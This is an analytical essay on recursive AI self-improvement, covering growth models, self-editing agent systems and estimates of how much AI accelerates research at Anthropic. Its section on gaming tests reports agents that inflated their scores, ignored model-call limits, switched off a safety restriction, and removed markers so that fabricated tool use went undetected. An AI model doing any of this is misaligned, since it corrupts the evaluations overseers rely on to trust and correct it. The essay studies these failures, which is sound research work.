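Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, growth is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. In this account, self-sustaining acceleration is temporary. That offers little reassurance, because even exponential growth at ten times the speed of human research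 would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a few years can confirm or rule out singular growth. A measure of capability can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI goes from making a mistake every hour to every day to never, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its share of correct answers only rises to 100%. The length of the tasks an AI can complete, a popular measure of progress, has a similar weakness.

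### Whether today's loop is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI is already close to self-sustaining acceleration, a much weaker condition than singular growth. It divides the self-improvement loop into three links and multiplies their strengths. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even with the number of staff and chips held fixed.

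They begin with the return to research, the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. They set this return at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips devoted to research. In Jones's terms, the return is λ divided by β, so a value of 1 is on the borderline. A company needs about 1% more research effort to keep up the same pace after efficiency rises by 1%.

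The next link is from better algorithms to capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmark scores into one number. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent amount of extra computing power would.

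The last link is how much a more capable model adds to research. For the loop to sustain itself, that extra 0.065 of a point must add at least 1% to research effort, so a full point must add at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence about this link, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, surveyed Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which gives the loop somewhat more than half the strength it needs. Cunningham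 and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only the engineers' own work, which is one part of research.

However, the 9% is an average, and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of AI development is counted. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would roughly double, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is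 lower and the threshold higher.

The calculation is useful mainly for showing what people need to measure. In a July note on the work, two researchers who contributed to it and work at the AI testing organisation METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop also seems to be getting stronger. *Iron Makes Iron* cites a later METR study which found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate.

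Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is narrower than how most people use the term. By that definition, capabilities that grow sixteenfold every year wouldn't count.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam uses the same model but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

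The most likely explanation is that the 9% relies on the engineers' own reports, which were too high. If the other two links stay the same, Naam's shortfall implies that each ECI point adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, research effort would then have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, rather than the factor of four the engineers reported.

That range fits evidence Naam considers important. He points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, so it makes sense to look at what they produce. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because a good AI assistant might save a researcher from running a useless one. Naam calls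 his calibration tentative.

### What a million more researchers would add

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI systems that could do all of AI development, from choosing questions to training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson's estimates from past software progress put β above zero, meaning that further improvements get harder to find as software advances. The case for a software explosion therefore depends on the number of automated researchers growing fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

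In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Naam cites another 2026 paper, by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4. Jones's model doesn't allow a λ that high, because in it extra researchers can duplicate work but never make one another more productive.

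Naam thinks both assumptions are much too optimistic. In the experiments he reviews, adding AI agents makes work faster, but the gains in solving harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Doubling the rate of progress would take 32 times as many agents if λ were 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if λ were 0.1. Even a small β would then stop the acceleration.

A large team of agents has produced at least one major result. OpenAI ran around 10,000 of them for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Naam replies that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed, and perhaps a thousand would have been enough.

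But the experiments may also underestimate what more agents could do. A hundred agents working on one hard problem tend to duplicate each other's work, but AI research contains many fairly separate problems that they could divide up. Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. An AI company could also avoid the duplication that λ measures by using more efficient software to make each agent think faster, as in Solomonoff's example. So Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that λ is 1 for copies of today's models working side by side, but we can't infer from it what λ would be for a whole research programme run by better models.

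### Whether chips hold everything up

Jones's equation includes researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other preliminary work, and 10% to final training runs.

Suppose a company has enough chips for a thousand experiments a month and suddenly gains a million AI researchers. If researchers and chips are strict complements, like drivers and buses, nearly all the new researchers will be useless. If researchers can substitute well for chips, they can make up for the shortage by planning each experiment more carefully, running smaller ones and learning more from the results. The software loop could then keep accelerating for much longer on the same chips.

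Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth by looking at how companies respond when the price of computing power changes relative to researchers' salaries. If companies readily switch to whichever has become cheaper, one can probably replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* includes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This suggests that agents can make up for a moderate loss of chips. But the survey measured preferences rather than results, and it doesn't show what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold with no new chips. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record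 number of experiments each in August 2026, but by then they had both more help from agents and more computing power, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful at all. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues indicates that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's result. Companies have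 been getting more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers might look for different methods.

Other essential inputs can cause the same problem. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth accelerates only if invention is fully automated. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part of the work, growth stays steady. A similar limit applies to improving the software itself. Suppose that half the cost of training a model comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI makes the first process free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to come in spurts, each ending when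 the parts that AI can't yet improve account for most of the cost.

Computing power isn't fixed. A better model can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops can produce acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though they expect the economic loops to work more slowly. For now, most of the money comes from investors, so a company can buy chips based on what investors expect its models to earn.

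In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill attribute the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

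## Programs that rewrite their own code

Growth models reduce self-improvement to a few numbers, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Experiments with programs that edit their own code test self-improvement more directly, but on a much smaller scale. A good test for these programs, suggested by *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a change that the program keeps alters how it makes the next one. A program that gets better at editing programs might pass, because it is one of the programs it edits.

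### Eurisko

The first famous attempt was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases", and stored them in the same form as everything else it reasoned about, so one heuristic could edit another. In 1981 it designed a strange fleet of ships that won the national championship of a science-fiction war game, and it won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit, because he regularly threw out the program's bad ideas.

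Then the progress stopped. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown attributed this to how the program wrote down its ideas. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using very short pieces of code in a language close to mathematics, so a small edit often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics took more code to express, and a small edit usually produced nonsense. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models largely remove the problem of nonsensical edits, because they have learned which edits make sense from an enormous amount of human-written code.

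### The Gödel machine

Eurisko had no reliable way to check whether an edit was an improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its environment, and its utility, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then works as follows:

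1. While the problem-solving program runs, a second program, the proof searcher, derives theorems from the axioms.
2. The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than continuing the search.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

The second step compares making the rewrite now with continuing to search, which might find an even better rewrite later. A successful proof therefore shows that waiting isn't worth it. This is why Schmidhuber could prove, in *Goedel Machines*, that every rewrite is the best available overall, not merely better than the old code. The guarantee covers only what can be proved from the axioms, and it fails if they describe the world wrongly.

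The design has remained impractical because useful proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber showed that his initial proof searcher is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. The searcher tries programs that write proofs, and each extra binary digit in such a program can halve its share of the running time. If the shortest program that writes a useful proof is 100 binary digits long and would take one second to run by itself, the search could take 2^100 seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

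A faster search wouldn't solve the whole problem. If an engineer gives a coding agent (a language model with a scaffold that lets it write and run code) a new tool for running tests, the tool may improve results with one model and worsen them with another. Proving in advance which will happen would require deriving the behaviour of billions of weights from axioms, which nobody knows how to do.

### Trusting a successor

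Even a machine that was very good at finding proofs couldn't check each of a smarter successor's decisions in advance, so it would need a general reason to trust them.

Suppose the machine reasons in a formal system called T and acts only when T proves that an action is safe. It considers a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, the machine would try to prove that any action T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem makes this impossible, because T can prove the statement "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T can already prove X.

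Let X be the statement "it is safe to switch off the reactor's cooling". If T could prove that X is true whenever T proves it, T could also prove X, whether or not X is true. A guarantee for everything T proves would also cover false statements such as 0 = 1, so T would prove that 0 = 1 and become useless.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and studied ways around it. The simplest is to give the successor a weaker formal system, whose reliability T can prove. But that successor has to give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

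Löb's theorem limits how certain a machine can be about its successors, but this limit doesn't affect every rewrite. For example, a machine can prove directly that a new sorting routine is faster and gives the same output, without trusting any future proofs. The theorem also implies little about how capable the successors could become.

### From proof to testing

A program that rewrites its own code can test a change and measure the result instead of proving that the change is an improvement. Because tests can be noisy or badly designed, the program will sometimes keep a change that makes it worse.

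In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a simple system that rewrites its own code. It starts with a short program, the improver, which takes any piece of code, uses a language model to generate possible improvements, scores them and returns the best. The improver is itself code, so it can take itself as input. Each version of the improver is scored by how well other programs perform after it has worked on them. In each round, the current improver produces the next one, while the language model stays the same.

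The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. Each string's label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. The program has to predict the labels of new strings without being told which positions count, and some of the labels it learns from are wrong. The improver's average score rose over the first three rounds when it used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model, but fell when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed edits, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little damage to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver.

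This resembles John von Neumann's suggestion, quoted in Zhang and colleagues' review of self-improving systems, that a machine below a critical size builds a simpler machine, while one above that size can build a machine at least as complex as itself. Three language models are far too few to establish a threshold, but the results show that the same loop can make programs better or worse depending on the model it uses.

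Zelikman and colleagues also gave an improver from the fourth round five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. There was no sign that later rounds brought larger gains than earlier ones. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself.

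### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil everything that follows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, avoided this by keeping an archive of old versions, as evolution keeps many lineages alive at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite files. It then repeats five steps:

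1. It picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement.
4. The resulting child takes a coding test, with ten tasks at first and more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

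The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets about 0.05, so the DGM will still occasionally build on it. This mattered because the line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

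Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source software, and Polyglot, which consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%, close to the 51% of the best openly available agent designed by people. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent made sensible engineering changes to its own code, learning to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, to try again when its first attempt changed nothing, and to compare several solutions before choosing one.

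To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset, on which the starting agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
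| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row matters most for the question of an intelligence explosion. There, the agents improve, but the agent that edits them does not. That version still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so roughly 60% of the progress came from ordinary trial and error. The rest came from letting improved agents do the editing, which is a real effect of self-improvement, though on SWE-bench it rests on single runs. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM gave similar scores.

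A run of the full DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version in which the original agent makes every edit cost roughly $10,000 and scored 11 points lower. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the full DGM kept improving while the cheaper version soon levelled off, but they don't show that the full DGM's later rounds went faster than its earlier ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gains carry over to other benchmarks and language models. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced its language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the original agent with the same model scored 19%. But when they put stronger models into the agent that developed on Polyglot, its advantage over the original shrank to little more than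 one percentage point.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat those Polyglot results as further evidence that the improvements are general. To me, the results seem better evidence of how much performance depends on the model. The original agent scored 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the best agent from 80 rounds of self-editing scored with the weaker model used in those rounds.

The DGM couldn't change its model's weights, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training code. That would bring it much closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI, but every round would then include training a model.

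### Judging agents by their descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes well is also good at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found it weak. In earlier systems, the score that guided the search correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with how good an agent's descendants eventually became.

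Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead scores an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes six of its ten tests, but its two children pass only three each, for a total of 12 out of 30, or 40%. Agent B passes four, and its two children pass seven each, for a total of 18 out of 30, or 60%. The DGM would tend to favor A, while the HGM favors B. The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor one early.

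The pooled score correlated with long-term success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The HGM's best score on SWE-bench was 56.67%, which beat the DGM's under the same conditions and took less than half the computing time. Wang and colleagues also developed an agent with the small model GPT-5 mini, then tested it with the larger GPT-5 on a different set of tasks, where it matched the best agents designed by people.

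Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how each agent's descendants would turn out could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that the system can repeat its tests at will, that only the final agent matters and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove most of what made the original problem hard, and HGM itself can only estimate how descendants will turn out from a limited number of tests. Its main contribution is the more practical finding that an agent's ability at a task can differ from its ability to improve, even when both consist of writing code.

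Researchers have since also tried to give the editing agent better information. In the DGM, each edit responds to one failure by one agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its own attempt with one by an agent from another lineage. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. All these systems improve the scaffold without changing the model's weights.

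### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve mainly edits other programs rather than its own scaffold. Its Gemini language models propose changes, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Some of these programs help to train and run Gemini.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also made a calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It sped up another calculation that many language models rely on by as much as 32.5%, and simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

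These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, and they are a real case of AI self-improvement, because a model helped to train its successors more cheaply. But they contribute very little to an intelligence explosion. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% cut in training time equals about three days of ordinary progress. It would take 69 such cuts, one after another, to halve the training time.

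AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one calculation cut training time by only 1% because that calculation was a small part of training. Yudkowsky described the same limit in Engelbart's tools. People chose which programs AlphaEvolve worked on and wrote the tests. A better scheduling rule doesn't help AlphaEvolve design circuits, so its gains carry over only through cheaper computing and later models. The figures describe separate improvements, so they don't show whether later rounds went faster.

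### Editing the improver itself

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents some of that year's strongest evidence that a program can get better at improving itself. The DGM's method of suggesting improvements was handwritten, fixed and suited only to coding. A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself.

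The new system (DGM-H) did about as well as the original DGM on Polyglot, but better on other kinds of work. It learned to predict which scientific papers a conference had accepted, and its accuracy was 71%, compared with 63% for an existing agent designed by people. It also learned to write the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The original DGM made no progress on either task until researchers rewrote its instructions by hand. It then did nearly as well as DGM-H, and the difference was not statistically significant.

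Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved the meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent so that it could edit the task agent but not itself, and gave it 50 rounds. With the original meta agent, the score typically stayed at 0. Meta agents that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots raised it to 0.63. The gain was almost the same when the researchers moved only the meta agent and started with a fresh task agent, so the meta agents had carried over their skill at improving task agents.

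The programs' own edits suggest where this skill came from. One program added code to track which versions had done well. Another kept notes, recording for example that one version rejected too many papers and that the next one overcorrected. Later versions read these notes before making further changes.

This is a small but genuine case of what Yampolskiy calls strong recursive self-improvement, though its significance is limited for two reasons. The original agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the achievement was learning to use that format. The head start also mostly disappeared over a longer run. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the meta agents edit themselves again and ran the system for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience seems to have made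 early progress faster without raising the level at which it slowed down.

That pattern fits a system whose language model never changes. Better notes and tools help it use the ability it has, but that ability is limited. The tests and the choice of tasks also stayed fixed, and the main experiments kept the same rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

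### Gaming the test

A program that keeps whichever changes score well will also keep changes that raise the score by cheating. Lenat ran into this problem more than forty years ago with Eurisko. One of its heuristics rose to nearly the highest possible rating, and he eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he had to make a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

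An early version of STOP's scoring code counted how many predictions matched the right answers. One improved program returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement, and the code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. More worryingly, when Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on how often a program could call the language model, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. In a separate test, GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements, usually giving efficiency as the reason. A written warning didn't reduce the rate.

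The clearest case comes from the DGM. Its language model sometimes faked tool use, writing out both the command and an invented result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the DGM to fix this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added markers to the log, and if the model copied those markers into its own text, the scoring program could detect the fabrication. One agent actually reduced the fabrication and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect 2 after only two edits by removing the markers, so the fabrication continued as before but went undetected. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the code that checked for them. Agents gamed the score more often when that code was left visible.

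In an ordinary experiment, someone who notices that an agent has cheated a broken scoring program can throw the result away. In a self-improving loop, the cheating agent has the best score, so it is more likely to become a parent, and its children inherit the trick. The score then stops measuring improvement, and more rounds or a more capable agent can make things worse. Testing on separate tasks helps catch agents that have memorised answers, but it won't catch this cheating if the same broken program scores those tasks.

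The obvious defence is to keep the test out of the agent's reach, as Lenat did. But a fixed test can only guide improvement in what it measures, and it stops being useful once agents get everything right. A system that improved without limit would need new and harder tests, which someone or something would have to write. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 system, develops its evaluators alongside its agents. It keeps the standard fixed for a while before changing it. This could keep the test challenging, but the evaluators can then go wrong as well as the agents.

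*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores a more radical approach, in which agents read each other's code and decide which changes to combine without looking at test scores. This means they can't game the scores. However, Zhang and colleagues report that models that criticise their own work usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their answers worse. Code may be easier to judge than an argument, but if an agent overrated its own edits, there would be no test result to reveal the mistake.

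## How much AI now speeds up AI research

The self-editing programs improved the code around a language model but did not change the model itself. AI companies release new models every few months, and by 2026 the existing models were doing much of the work on their successors. It is hard to tell how much this speeds up AI progress, because most published figures measure something else. For example, an engineer with an AI assistant might write eight times as much code and get twice as much useful work done, while her company's models improve only slightly faster.

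### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some of the most detailed figures on output. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

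That eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a line count doesn't measure quality. Engineers also choose different tasks when code takes less effort to write. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But probably no one would have spent four years on it, so we can't count the fixes as four years of saved work.

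Even so, the gain could be large. Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. Such estimates depend on how much code matters to research. In one common economic model, total output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power. Eight times as much code doubles total output if that power is one third, but raises it by only 23% if the power is one tenth.

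The quality of AI-written code is less of a problem than it was. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude decided what counted as a success, which is a reason for some caution. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a version of SWE-bench.

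The staff's own productivity estimates are much higher than Kwa's lower bound. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they produced around twelve times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

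These answers are unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey. Anthropic also expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below fourfold, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

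According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if all its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. That includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that AI is already that useful. Even if a programmer finishes her code in a quarter of the time, she still has to wait just as long for a training run to end.

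### Experiments with a fixed goal

Tests with a fixed goal give better evidence of what the models can do, because nobody has to guess how much the models helped. In Anthropic's test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

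The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52 means little by itself. Since all the models had the same task, comparing their results is more informative, and it shows very rapid progress at this kind of work. Real training code has far less room for improvement. When AlphaEvolve worked on Gemini's training code, it cut the training time by 1%.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured progress across the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone (0%) and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

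The agents designed every experiment themselves, which makes this much closer to real research than speeding up a piece of code. They also had about ten times the 80 hours that two people would work between them in an ordinary week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies release. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas against one score is likely to find some that work only in that setting.

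A larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had a similar result. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is more convincing than a contest with two people over one problem. But someone had already worked out how to measure each failure, which is often the hardest part of safety research. Once there is a measure, an agent can keep trying methods until the score improves.

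Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI research arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without producing any big new ideas.

### Choosing what to try next

People still make most of the decisions about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic regards this judgement, called research taste, as the main advantage its researchers still have over Claude.

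To see whether Claude was catching up, Anthropic reviewed real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It rated the model's idea better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

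Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in researchers' work, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. The improvement from one model to the other is more informative, although it amounts to about 17 moments and a Claude model judged the comparisons.

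Models do worse when they have to judge whole research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs in AI safety. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, so its score is only modest evidence that even the best model can judge proposals better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

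In the "shadow evaluations" of 2026, AI agents attempted research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. Those researchers read the two papers that the agents produced and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please about a problem they have worked on themselves. Still, the agents failed a test of the whole research process, from an open question to a finished paper.

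Anthropic suggests that taste may be an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The session test fits that suggestion, but the repeat of TASTE doesn't, because the newer models did no better than the old ones. A company can also partly make up for poor taste by trying more ideas, which works well when each experiment is a one-minute calculation but badly when it is a three-month training run.

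### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of this shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question directly. It resulted from work METR staff did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

METR had far more information than outsiders usually get. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and about fifteen interviews with key staff. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague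 without that conflict checked this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to thezvi, before seeing the data, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

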